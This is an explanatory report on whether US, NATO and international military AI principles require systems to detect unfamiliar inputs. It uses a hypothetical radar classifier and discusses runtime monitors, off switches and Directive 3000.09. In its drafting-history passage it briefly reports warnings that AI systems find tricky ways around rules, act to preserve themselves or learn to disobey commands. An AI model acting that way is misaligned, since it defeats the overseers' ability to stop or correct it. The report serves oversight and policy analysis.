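# The governability principle for military AI and whether it requires systems to detect unfamiliar conditions

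## What the principle says, and what self-monitoring means

The governability principle is one of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. It concerns control over military AI systems when they do something nobody planned. The full text is in the department's press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Under the heading "Governable", the department says it will "design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfill their intended functions". The text adds two abilities: one to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and one to "disengage or deactivate" any deployed system that shows "unintended behavior".

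The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, had recommended a set of principles the previous October. They apply to combat and non-combat functions alike. The other four are:

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation behind it.
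- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for its whole life.

Of the Department of Defense's five AI ethics principles, only "Governable" names a remedy for a deployed system that misbehaves. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, briefed reporters on the adoption on 24 February 2020, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes him explaining that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems. An off switch helps only once someone or something has noticed that it should be used, and that detection is harder to build than the switch.

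The administration now calls the department the Department of War. An executive order of September 2025 made that a secondary title, which officials may use in correspondence, public communications and non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). Only Congress can change the legal name. The House passed a defence bill with the new name in July 2026, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

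### A classifier that always returns a label

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence operator is watching a radar screen. Each moving object in range produces a track, a series of echoes from which software can work out position, speed, height and something about shape. The software labels each track as an aircraft, missile, drone or bird. The task is real. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) cites radar measurements of birds and drones, and work on classifying radar tracks to find drones in civilian airspace. One day a balloon, which fits none of the four classes, comes into range. The examples from which the software learned included no balloons.

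Software of this kind is a trained classifier. Older programs follow a procedure that people wrote line by line. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that in machine learning, developers have a model learn a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs. This is called supervised learning when each example comes with its true label, such as "drone" for a track that was a drone. The learned procedure is stored as numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, so an inspector cannot read through them to find the part that deals with balloons.

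According to the same guidebook, many AI components also cannot be tested comprehensively in the traditional way, partly because small changes in input can change the output and partly because the output depends on the training data in complex ways. Some unexpected behavior will therefore appear in service.

Why does the balloon get a label at all? In the usual design the last stage of the model computes one score for each class and converts the scores into shares, with a formula that engineers call softmax. For the bird class it reads:

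share of bird = exp(bird) / [exp(aircraft) + exp(missile) + exp(drone) + exp(bird)]

The four shares are always positive and add up to one, so they cannot all be low. The class with the largest share becomes the label. If the balloon scores 1 for aircraft, 0 for missile, 2 for drone and 6 for bird, the share of bird is about 97%. If every score then drops by 10, as if the evidence for all four classes had collapsed, the share of bird is still 97%, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The share measures only how bird scores relative to the other three classes, not how much the object resembles a bird.

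Ordinary training does not correct this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to contain features that separate the two. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal description of the dogs overlapped heavily with its description of the cats, because nothing in its training had rewarded it for telling them apart. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed mathematically that a common type of network almost always gives high-confidence predictions for inputs far from its training data. They also proposed a training method that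 lowered this confidence, so developers can reduce the problem if they set out to.

Adding a fifth class called "other" would not solve the problem, because developers would have to fill it with examples, and they can only collect examples of things they have thought of. Li and colleagues count an added "unseen" class among the fixes that do not solve the basic problem.

### The terms

The *training distribution* is the range and mix of inputs from which a model learned. For the radar classifier, that means the types of object, distances, weather and radar settings in its training examples, and how often each occurred. *Novelty detection* means recognising, during use, an input unlike those in the training distribution.

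Researchers mostly call this out-of-distribution detection, but the term overlaps with several others. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) puts it in one framework with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection, because these fields had developed separately and the small differences between them often confused people. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) sets out a narrower usage in which novelty detection concerns only new kinds of content, so the balloon would count but a familiar drone seen through heavy rain would not. The wider sense, which covers both, is better suited to judging a military system, because rain can mislead a classifier too.

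The *operating domain* is the declared set of conditions (place, weather, sensors, targets and tasks) in which a system is meant to work. The term in civil standards is "operational design domain". Because people specify these conditions in advance, software can use simple rules to check many of them, such as whether an object is within 40 kilometres or the radar is in an approved mode.

The operating domain and the training distribution need not coincide. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used 12,212 synthetic images for training software that finds runways during landing. Only about 64% of the images fell within the range of positions and angles in the operating domain for that task. The balloon is the opposite case. Distance, weather and radar mode are all within bounds, but the training data contained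 nothing like it. The declared domain may well be limited to "aircraft, missiles, drones and birds only", but in the radar example only the classifier could enforce that rule, and it has no label for a balloon.

A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a response. A novelty detector is one type. Others check the operating domain, or look for signs of error in the model's outputs or internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives some reason to check the internal workings. It describes a failure in which the image looks valid and the output is confident, but the internal features the model normally relies on are missing. Self-monitoring means that the system has its own runtime monitors, rather than relying entirely on the operator to notice problems.

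Two numbers describe how well a novelty detector works. The *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags every input has a perfect detection rate.

The remaining terms describe what happens after an alarm. *Disengaging* the classifier means taking it out of the task while the radar and display keep running, whereas *deactivating* it means switching it off. After disengagement, a *fallback* takes over: the operator sorts the tracks by hand, a simpler program sorts them, or the system comes to a safe stop.

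### From an unfamiliar input to an unintended consequence

In the worst case, the balloon sets off four events in a row. Each can also happen without the one before it, though the four are easy to mistake for a single event.

| Event | With the balloon | The same event without the one before it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A balloon comes into radar range | (nothing comes before it) |
| Wrong output | The classifier labels it "bird" | The classifier labels an ordinary drone, of a model common in its training data, "bird" |
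| Unintended behaviour | The display hides birds to reduce clutter, so the track vanishes | The label is right, but a software fault attaches it to the neighbouring track |
| Unintended consequence | A helicopter crew gets no warning and flies into the balloon | Everything works as designed, the gunners hit a hostile drone, and the wreckage falls on a house |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how unfamiliar inputs relate to wrong outputs, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network correctly labelled 93.7% of test images of the same kind as its training images. So it mislabelled about six in a hundred familiar images, and a flawless novelty detector would have flagged none of them.

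They then brightened the images. The network was still right 80.4% of the time at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three, and 37.9% at four. Guérin and colleagues find no objective point on that scale at which the images become unfamiliar. A detector that rejected every image at factor two as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues distinguish the set of inputs on which the model is right from the set of inputs that belong to the training distribution. A perfect error monitor rejects everything outside the first set, and a perfect novelty detector rejects everything outside the second. They would agree on every input only if the model were right about everything familiar and wrong about everything unfamiliar. The second part of that condition does hold for a wholly new class, such as the balloon, because any label the model gives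 it must be wrong.

Whether a classifier's wrong output leads to unintended behaviour depends on the rest of the system. A system that combines labels from many radar sweeps may correct for a single wrong one, so the operator never sees it. A system can also behave in unintended ways even if its classifier makes no errors, as the software fault in the table shows.

For the last step, the department has official definitions, at least for weapons, that separate what happens to the system from what happens to people and property. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines a "failure" as lost or degraded function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes it lists include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against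 people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, which includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The directive also explains that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

A novelty detector registers only one of the four events, the unfamiliar input. It would raise no alarm for the mislabelled ordinary drone, the swapped label or the wreckage on the house. Dario and colleagues would restrict the detector to that role and let it examine only the input data and the information that comes with it. If an alarm comes from the model's internal workings, an engineer cannot tell whether the input was strange or the model misread something ordinary.

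Still, the best argument for monitoring unfamiliar inputs is that they come first, so an alarm can reach the operator before the label does. A warning must arrive before a consequence to help avoid it, and in the balloon case it could hardly come earlier. The argument is weaker for a system that errs mostly on familiar inputs, where a monitor that looks for errors directly would do more good.

The 2020 wording leaves open whether a system must detect unfamiliar conditions. It refers to "unintended consequences" and "unintended behavior", the last two events in the table, but does not mention unfamiliar inputs. The builders of the radar classifier could read it as a reason to add a novelty detector, or they could rely on an attentive operator and a switch. The remaining question is whether any published principle, directive or technical standard requires such a system to detect the balloon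 as unfamiliar.

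## Reading the obligation in the US, NATO and 2023 texts

The advisers who drafted the US principle considered the balloon problem in general terms. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems doing risky work must notice when they have left the conditions they were meant for. It put that sentence in its explanation of the governability principle, not in the principle itself, and the officials who later wrote the American, NATO and international texts did not include it. The wording of those texts differs, sometimes by only a word or two, and these differences change a builder's duties.

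### The Board's proposal and its last-minute change

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked for the principles in 2018. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some 4,000 Google employees had petitioned their company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI, and the Defense Department feared more such resistance from Silicon Valley. The Defense Innovation Board started from 25 draft principles and approved five on 31 October 2019. The fifth, in the Board's *AI Principles*, calls for AI systems that can "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". It also calls for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" when a deployed system shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

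The words "human or automated" were a late addition. Klare reports that the draft referred only to an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems", and that some members argued this left too much to chance. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) do not record the arguments, but they note that deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'", that technical difficulties got in the way (several members had dialled in), and that the vote was unanimous.

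Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports a warning from Danny Hillis, a technologist who had built AI systems, that they find "very tricky ways around the rules" and that their behaviour is sometimes self-preserving. He wanted a reliable off switch that either a person or a machine could trigger. Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University was concerned about systems in the field doing things their makers did not intend. Milo Medin of Google said engineers might build the switch as a separate piece of hardware, or a dedicated processor, that supervises the software and prevents it from doing certain forbidden things.

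The amendment says "human *or* automated", so a system with an automatic cut-out and no human control would satisfy it. Military Times describes the amendment as a compromise in the debate over whether to require explicitly that people be able to turn the system off.

### What the department's lawyers changed

When the department adopted the principles in February 2020, it dropped three of the Board's phrases. One was "unintended harm or disruption", which became "unintended consequences". The new phrase is broader, since a consequence need not be harmful, and it is harder to build a detector for. Another was "escalatory". Escalatory behaviour still counts as unintended behaviour, so the scope did not shrink, but the text no longer names the example that worried arms-control specialists most, a machine making a crisis worse.

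The department's third deletion was "human or automated". Without those words, the adopted text is almost identical to the Board's draft before the amendment that the Board's members had spent their meeting arguing about.

General Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers, who wanted language suitable for the department, and said the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations, according to Military Times. He also said the department had gone further than the Board in the Traceable principle, which now covers all "relevant personnel" rather than only "technical experts".

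Two less noticed edits, to the Reliable principle, may matter more for unfamiliar conditions. The Defense Innovation Board wanted each system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and to have its "safety, security, and robustness" tested within that domain. The department replaced "domain of use" with "uses" and "robustness" with "effectiveness". A domain has limits, so a system can end up outside it, but the radar classifier is still being used to sort air tracks when the balloon arrives. Robustness, in engineering, is how well performance holds up when conditions change or inputs go wrong, so a system can be effective in every test its developers thought of without being robust.

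### The sentence that never reached the principle

The Defense Innovation Board gave its reasons in a longer supporting document, also titled *AI Principles*. Chapter 3 says that AI systems can be expected to fail, sometimes "in surprising ways", and that the real world offers many opportunities for failure. It concludes that designers should make sure a system stays governable when it moves outside its domain of use.

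The Board then nearly demands novelty detection. It writes that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and must be able to detect when they shift outside their intended domain. Some systems should then turn to a human operator for guidance, and others should halt. The radar classifier would pass the balloon to the operator as an unknown, or give it no label.

The Board also says system architects need to design for self-monitoring, as well as isolation and safe interruption. It reasons that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time because of the scale of interactions, the time and the cost.

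But whether the demand applies depends on "the significance or risk level of a particular task". According to a footnote, it matters for high-risk purposes in less mature applications and less for low-risk, mature ones. The Board also introduces the passage as a subject for more research. So in 2019 it was describing something it thought dangerous systems would need but engineers did not yet fully know how to build.

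This explanation is not binding. The Defense Innovation Board states that it is an independent advisory committee and does not speak for the department, and the department adopted a revised set of principles. The best argument for reading the adopted principle in light of the explanation is Shanahan's remark about "spirit and intent". The best argument against is the edit to the Reliable principle. The lawyers removed the domain of use from the text, so it is hard to read into it a duty to notice when a system leaves that domain.

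### NATO's version

NATO adopted six principles in its AI strategy of October 2021, including a Governability principle that closely resembles the American one. Under it, applications "will allow for" suitable interaction between people and machines, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to take steps when a system behaves in unintended ways.

NATO's text adds human-machine interaction, which it does not define but which would presumably include displays, alerts and manual controls. It also changes the last item, where the steps are "such as disengagement or deactivation". Those are the only two remedies in the American text. Under NATO's wording, a builder could offer something milder, such as limiting the radar classifier to tracks that a second sensor confirms. That is sensible engineering, since switching off an air-defence aid during an attack can be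 worse than tolerating its errors.

NATO's Reliability principle keeps the Board's word "robustness", which the Pentagon had dropped, but refers to "use cases" rather than a domain. NATO describes its principles as a baseline for its members, some of which already had their own. It has stated that the principles apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems.

The revised strategy of July 2024 keeps the wording of the six principles, at least in the public summary, but changes the approach to testing. The 2021 strategy said that national test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions. NATO now wants an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluating AI, along with standards and assessment templates, and says that allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application can be used in line with the principles. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT*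 (2024) describes the new passages on testing as much more detailed and directive.

This makes the 2021 wording harder to apply. To judge whether the radar classifier meets the Governability principle, a test facility would have to decide what counts as an ability to detect and how good that ability must be. The summary contains no threshold for either. NATO has left certification work to a separate review board.

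### The 2023 declaration, in two versions

The US State Department presented a political declaration on military AI on 16 February 2023, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague. The declaration extended the American and NATO principles to any state willing to endorse them. Its wording on detection is the firmest of all the texts here, but the revised version from November is much softer on this point.

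Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February guidelines. Under them, states "should design and engineer" their AI capabilities "so that they possess" two abilities. One is to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the other is to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. A separate sentence adds that states should "also implement other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures. The guidelines therefore called for detection in every system and applied the qualifier "appropriate" only to the other safeguards.

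The November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* merges the two sentences. Under paragraph J, states should implement "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures", and the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences is now an example of such a safeguard, introduced by "such as". Disengaging and deactivating are now examples of ways to respond. A state could therefore claim to have followed paragraph J by choosing other safeguards, such as more thorough testing before deployment, without giving its systems any means of detection.

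The clause on systems that keep learning after deployment changed in a similar way. In the February version, such systems "should also be subject to a monitoring process" to check that critical safety features had not degraded. In the November version, states should ensure that those features have not degraded "through processes such as monitoring", which makes monitoring one way of reaching the same goal. Neither version would help with the balloon, because the clause covers only systems that change in service, and the radar classifier's parameters could stay fixed for years. The clause also concerns the system's own safety features, whereas the balloon is a change in the system's input.

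The November text dropped February's sentence on nuclear weapons, which had said that states should keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using them. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped to develop the declaration, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks later went through the November text paragraph by paragraph. Their paper, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), does not discuss the removal.

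Their comments on paragraph J are useful to an assessor, though. They write that safeguards can operate throughout a system's life, including during design, development and operations, and that more serious potential consequences call for more stringent safeguards. Their example is the AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct equipment on space-launch vehicles, which reacts much faster than people watching the flight and pressing a button. Here a machine is monitoring a machine, but the case is easier than the balloon because a monitor can measure how far a rocket has strayed from its planned path, and a radar has no such path for everything that might fly past it.

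The softer text attracted support that the firmer one had not. As of late October 2023, the State Department had announced no endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law. On 1 November, Vice President Harris announced 32, and Steene and Jenks report that more joined within days. The wording of paragraph J may not be the only reason, since the nuclear sentence had also been removed and diplomats had had eight more months to seek support.

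Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration neither adds to nor changes states' obligations under international law, so endorsing it creates no legal duty. Endorsing states do say that they will implement its measures and publish appropriate information about how they are doing so. An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the original February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", according to the American Society of International Law's note.

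At the 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague, 57 governments agreed on a general call to action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. The *Blueprint for Action* of September 2024 (REAIM, 2024) is more detailed but contains less on detection than either version of the declaration. It calls for "appropriate safeguards to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences" but does not mention an ability to detect them or to switch a system off. Continuous monitoring appears only in a list of measures that participants promise to discuss further. The Blueprint does, however, restore the nuclear weapons language from the declaration's February version almost word for word.

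| Text | Who or what has the ability to detect | What it should detect | Response to unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | AI systems | Unintended harm or disruption | Human or automated disengagement or deactivation |
| Department of Defense, February 2020 | AI capabilities, or possibly the department | Unintended consequences | Disengagement or deactivation, by whom unstated |
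| NATO, October 2021 | Unstated; applications "allow for" it | Unintended consequences | Steps "such as" disengagement or deactivation |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | AI capabilities | Unintended consequences | Disengagement or deactivation |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Unstated; detection is one example of a safeguard | Unintended consequences | A response, "for example" disengaging or deactivating |
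| REAIM, September 2024 | No ability to detect mentioned | (safeguards should reduce the risk of unintended consequences) | None mentioned |

### Who has to do the detecting?

Suppose the builders of the radar classifier include no monitor and rely on the operator. Whether they have met the principle depends on whether "the ability to detect" must belong to the system or can belong to the operator.

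On the *self-monitoring reading*, the system must contain a detector, which could be part of the model or a separate component like Medin's supervising processor. The Board defined an AI system as a larger system with an AI component, so a monitor separate from the model would still count as part of the system. On the *organisational reading*, the people and procedures around the system do the detecting. Operators watch the screen, analysts review the logs, and test teams look for problems before deployment. The system only has to make this possible.

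The grammar of the 2020 text suggests self-monitoring but does not settle the matter. The department will engineer AI capabilities to fulfil their functions "while possessing" the two abilities, which most naturally means that the AI capabilities possess them. But the phrase could also refer to the department, just as "while keeping costs down" refers to the airline in "the airline will train pilots to fly at night while keeping costs down". The second ability gives this reading some support, because to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" sounds like a commander's action rather than a classifier's.

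The Board's original had less of this ambiguity. Its subject was "AI systems", so the ability could not belong to the department, and it mentioned humans only in connection with disengagement. The most straightforward reading is that the system detects the problem and then either a person or a machine stops the system. The February 2023 text is just as clear, since "they" in "so that they possess" can only refer to the AI capabilities. NATO's "will allow for" fits the organisational reading better, because an application can allow for an ability that somebody else has. In the November declaration, detection is a safeguard that a state implements, and the state can choose where to put it.

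The drafting history is mixed on whether a system must monitor itself. Chapter 3 of the supporting document favours self-monitoring, at least for risky systems, but the members' remarks differ. Medin had a supervising machine in mind. McQuade, as Federal News Network quotes him, said the principle "should allow us to be able to disengage", where "us" can only mean the organisation. Medin's supervising machine would not have caught the balloon, because it enforces a list of things the software must never do, and calling a slow object "bird" is unlikely to be on that list.

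Two considerations of substance weigh more than the grammar, and they pull against each other.

One is the phrase "detect and avoid", which only an early warning can satisfy. The balloon's track never appears on the display, so the operator has no reason to suspect an error. An analyst might find it in the logs the following week, too late to stop the helicopter from hitting the balloon. Whenever a system acts faster than people can follow, or filters what they see, the organisational reading provides for detection but not avoidance.

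The other is the word "consequences". The classifier cannot detect the helicopter, the commander's intentions or who relies on the display. Recognising an unintended consequence takes knowledge of the world and of people's intentions that a model sorting radar tracks does not have. On a strict reading, then, only the organisation can perform the task. A built-in monitor can at most detect something that tends to come before a bad consequence, such as an unfamiliar input or an output that breaks a rule.

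If the builders rely on people, they should be able to tell an assessor which person would notice, what that person would be looking at, and whether there would be time to act. They have no good answer in the balloon case. If they rely on a monitor, they should explain what it detects and why that gives warning of the consequences they fear. Novelty detection is a good candidate for the balloon, but none of the adopted texts names it, and a builder who chose a different kind of monitor would still satisfy even the strictest reading of them.

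### The argument over vague wording

The drafters had reasons for leaving so much open. As Steene and Jenks point out, military AI includes software for payroll, accounting and recruitment as well as weapons. A single standard would be too strict for payroll or too lax for weapons. The Defense Innovation Board similarly wrote that reasonable measures will vary with the system and its domain of use.

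The Board also considered an absolute rule but did not adopt it. In a footnote, it suggested discussing whether the department should design AI systems that can be disabled completely. It noted that the department already uses weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. The Board also thought it reasonable to worry about systems that learn to disobey commands, and it worded the principle to accommodate both concerns.

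Limited knowledge may also explain why the Board set no detection rate. In 2019 it was calling for more research into how systems reason under uncertainty, and any rate it set would have been a guess. Federal News Network quotes McQuade declining to call the principles "timeless" because the field was still evolving. Similarly, the November declaration says states should "minimize" unintended bias because eliminating it entirely is unattainable, according to Steene and Jenks.

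The reply is that this standard is too open for anyone to fail, because "the ability to detect" does not specify how much ability is required. A monitor that catches one balloon in a hundred has some ability to detect balloons, and so does an operator who happens to see one. "Appropriate" in paragraph J is even looser, because each state decides what is appropriate and no outside body checks its decision.

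That reply goes a little too far. A system with no monitor, no operator watching and no means of stopping it would fail the 2020 text on any reading. And because safeguards should grow with the possible consequences, a force would have a hard time defending as appropriate a decision to monitor its payroll software more closely than its air defences. But the texts provide no way to tell a good detector from a poor one, and most of the practical disagreement over unfamiliar inputs is likely to be about how good a detector is.

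Variety among systems does not rule out specific requirements either. Klare reports that the Arms Control Association, which publishes the article, asked in its submission to the Board for autonomous systems to deactivate automatically if they lose contact with their human operators. The Board did not include this in its principles, and it would be a bad rule for some systems, such as a submarine drone that has to stay silent for days. But a tester can check whether a system complies by cutting the link and seeing whether the system deactivates.

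## Finding the rule that binds a US programme

A programme manager deciding whether the radar classifier needs a novelty detector can find the governability principle, or something close to it, in several US documents with different levels of authority. A memorandum from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense sets out what the leadership wants, often without a procedure for achieving it. A directive is standing policy that assigns duties to particular officials. Guidelines and toolkits are practical aids. None of these documents binds the classifier's manufacturer directly, so the manufacturer has to provide for detecting unfamiliar inputs only if the programme office writes that requirement into the contract.

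The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces much of the chain in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The table adds the presidential documents.

| Document | Who must follow it | What it contains on detection or monitoring | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's memorandum, February 2020 | The whole department | An ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences | Stands |
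| Deputy secretary's memorandum, May 2021 | The whole department, as priorities | "Real-time monitoring" | Stands |
| Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, June 2022 | Offices with tasks under it | Continuous oversight of the department's AI use | Stands |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Everyone in the department who builds, buys, tests or uses weapons with autonomous functions | A duty to stop or ask the operator; monitoring for changed conditions | Stands, with an update overdue |
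| Framework under National Security Memorandum 25, 2024 | National security agencies | Monitoring practices | No longer in force |
| Secretary's AI strategy, January 2026 | The whole department | No detection duty, in GAO's account | Stands |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | National security agencies | An ability to monitor "operation and outcomes" | Stands |

### Two memorandums and a plan

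The secretary of defense adopted the principles in a memorandum dated 21 February 2020, three days before General Shanahan's briefing. They contain no guidance for testers beyond the wording already discussed, which specifies no detection method or threshold.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets". FedScoop lists them as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the AI ecosystem and the workforce. These are mostly organisational priorities. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also lists "real-time monitoring" of the technology among the tenets, which is closer to a runtime monitor than anything in the governability principle.

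The phrase does not specify what to monitor. Suppose the radar classifier's builders add a dashboard that counts the tracks it sorts each minute and turns red if the count falls to zero. That is real-time monitoring, but the dashboard would stay green while the classifier labelled the balloon a bird. The memorandum also has limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told the broadcaster that it is "not a department instruction" but something the department "has signaled that should be implemented".

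Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Pathway in June 2022. It is 47 pages long and organised around the six tenets. According to GAO, it has 64 lines of effort, meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The Pathway assigns each line of effort to an office, and an office can complete its task without adding a monitor to any particular radar.

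FedScoop reports that, under its governance tenet, the Pathway directs officials to modernise their structures for continuous oversight of the department's AI use and to give users and developers a way to raise concerns. This fits the organisational reading of the principle, but an operator who never sees the balloon's track cannot raise a concern about it.

The military services and defence agencies must staff and fund their own share of the 64 efforts, and GAO found the work incomplete in 2026. The Pathway is still the department's plan, and Directive 3000.09 gives it more authority for weapons.

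Two other documents offer practical guidance. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, issued Responsible AI guidelines in 2021 for the projects it runs. In 2023, the CDAO released a Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary process for checking a project against the principles. A programme can use either to decide which questions to ask about unfamiliar inputs. Neither has the standing of a directive, so an assessor who finds that a team skipped the Toolkit has found a lapse in good practice, but not necessarily a breach.

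### The directive on autonomy in weapons

For weapons, the binding rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. The current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023, covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

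Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 revision of the directive did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) described it as adding broad ethics principles while still forbidding no weapon. That addition matters a good deal for the governability principle, because the directive reproduces all five principles word for word. It says the AI in these weapons "will be consistent with" them and with the Pathway, whereas the 2023 political declaration used "should".

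Consistency is hard to test, though, because the principles set no threshold and most of the Pathway consists of tasks for offices rather than requirements for weapons. One requirement does apply to the weapons themselves, which the services must design to use "robust AI" (a term the directive defines by reference to the Pathway) so that they are resilient in "real-world settings" and against spoofing.

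The directive requires the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to work together on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. The directive itself contains no testable requirement for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When it was issued, the CDAO answered to the deputy secretary. According to GAO, the CDAO has been under that same under secretary since August 2025, so a single chain of command is now responsible for developing the requirements.

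### The duty to stop or ask

One provision comes close to requiring systems to detect unfamiliar conditions. Weapons must complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is more specific than the governability principle because it states both when the weapon must respond and how.

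Suppose the army connects the radar classifier to a gun that fires at drones without human approval. The commander allows it to fire only during the next two hours, only within five kilometres, and only at drones. The gun can check the time against a clock and the distance against the radar's range measurement, but it can check the type of target only against the classifier's label. If the classifier now labels the balloon a drone, all three checks pass and the gun fires at a target the commander ruled out, with no way to detect the error.

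So the duty to stop presupposes that the weapon or its operator detects the breach. The directive does not specify how, and it does not mention novelty detection or set a detection rate or a false alarm rate. It does require an interface that gives operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But in this example the gun's status is normal, since the radar works, the software is running, and the label has a high share.

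There is a reasonable argument that the duty implies detection anyway. A weapon cannot reliably stop at a limit it cannot sense, so whoever sets the limit must also provide the means of sensing it. On this view, the programme manager determines what the weapon must detect by choosing which limits to declare. A programme that declares only a time and an area would need a clock and a position fix. But "operational constraints" is broad enough to include a limit such as "engage only objects of a kind that the classifier learned from", and a gun under that limit would have trouble meeting the directive without some form of novelty detection.

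The provision's wording weakens this argument because it lists the duty among things in which testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence". A programme could run a thousand trial engagements, find that the gun almost never fires at anything but drones, and claim sufficient confidence with no detector at all. The strength of that claim would depend on which objects flew past during the trials. For weapons that need approval from senior officials, the same duty also applies to the design, which the officials verify before formal development begins. The case for a built-in way to detect unfamiliar conditions is stronger there, because the officials must examine the design itself and cannot yet have operational results.

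### Testing before and after a weapon enters service

The testing duties indirectly support testing with unfamiliar inputs. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic environments, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". An enemy who learned that the gun mistakes balloons for drones would release balloons until it ran out of ammunition. A tester therefore has good grounds to test the radar with flying objects that appear nowhere in the specification.

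However, another clause requires testing to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the programme's requirements do not mention unfamiliar objects, the AI can pass without being tested on any.

After the initial operational trials, changes to the weapon trigger further testing to check that critical safety features have not degraded. The director of operational test and evaluation, the department's chief tester for realistic trials, decides what data the programme must collect. Testers look for new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe the weapon's status, and study how the weapon behaves in each. Encountering a balloon would not trigger this testing, because it does not change the weapon.

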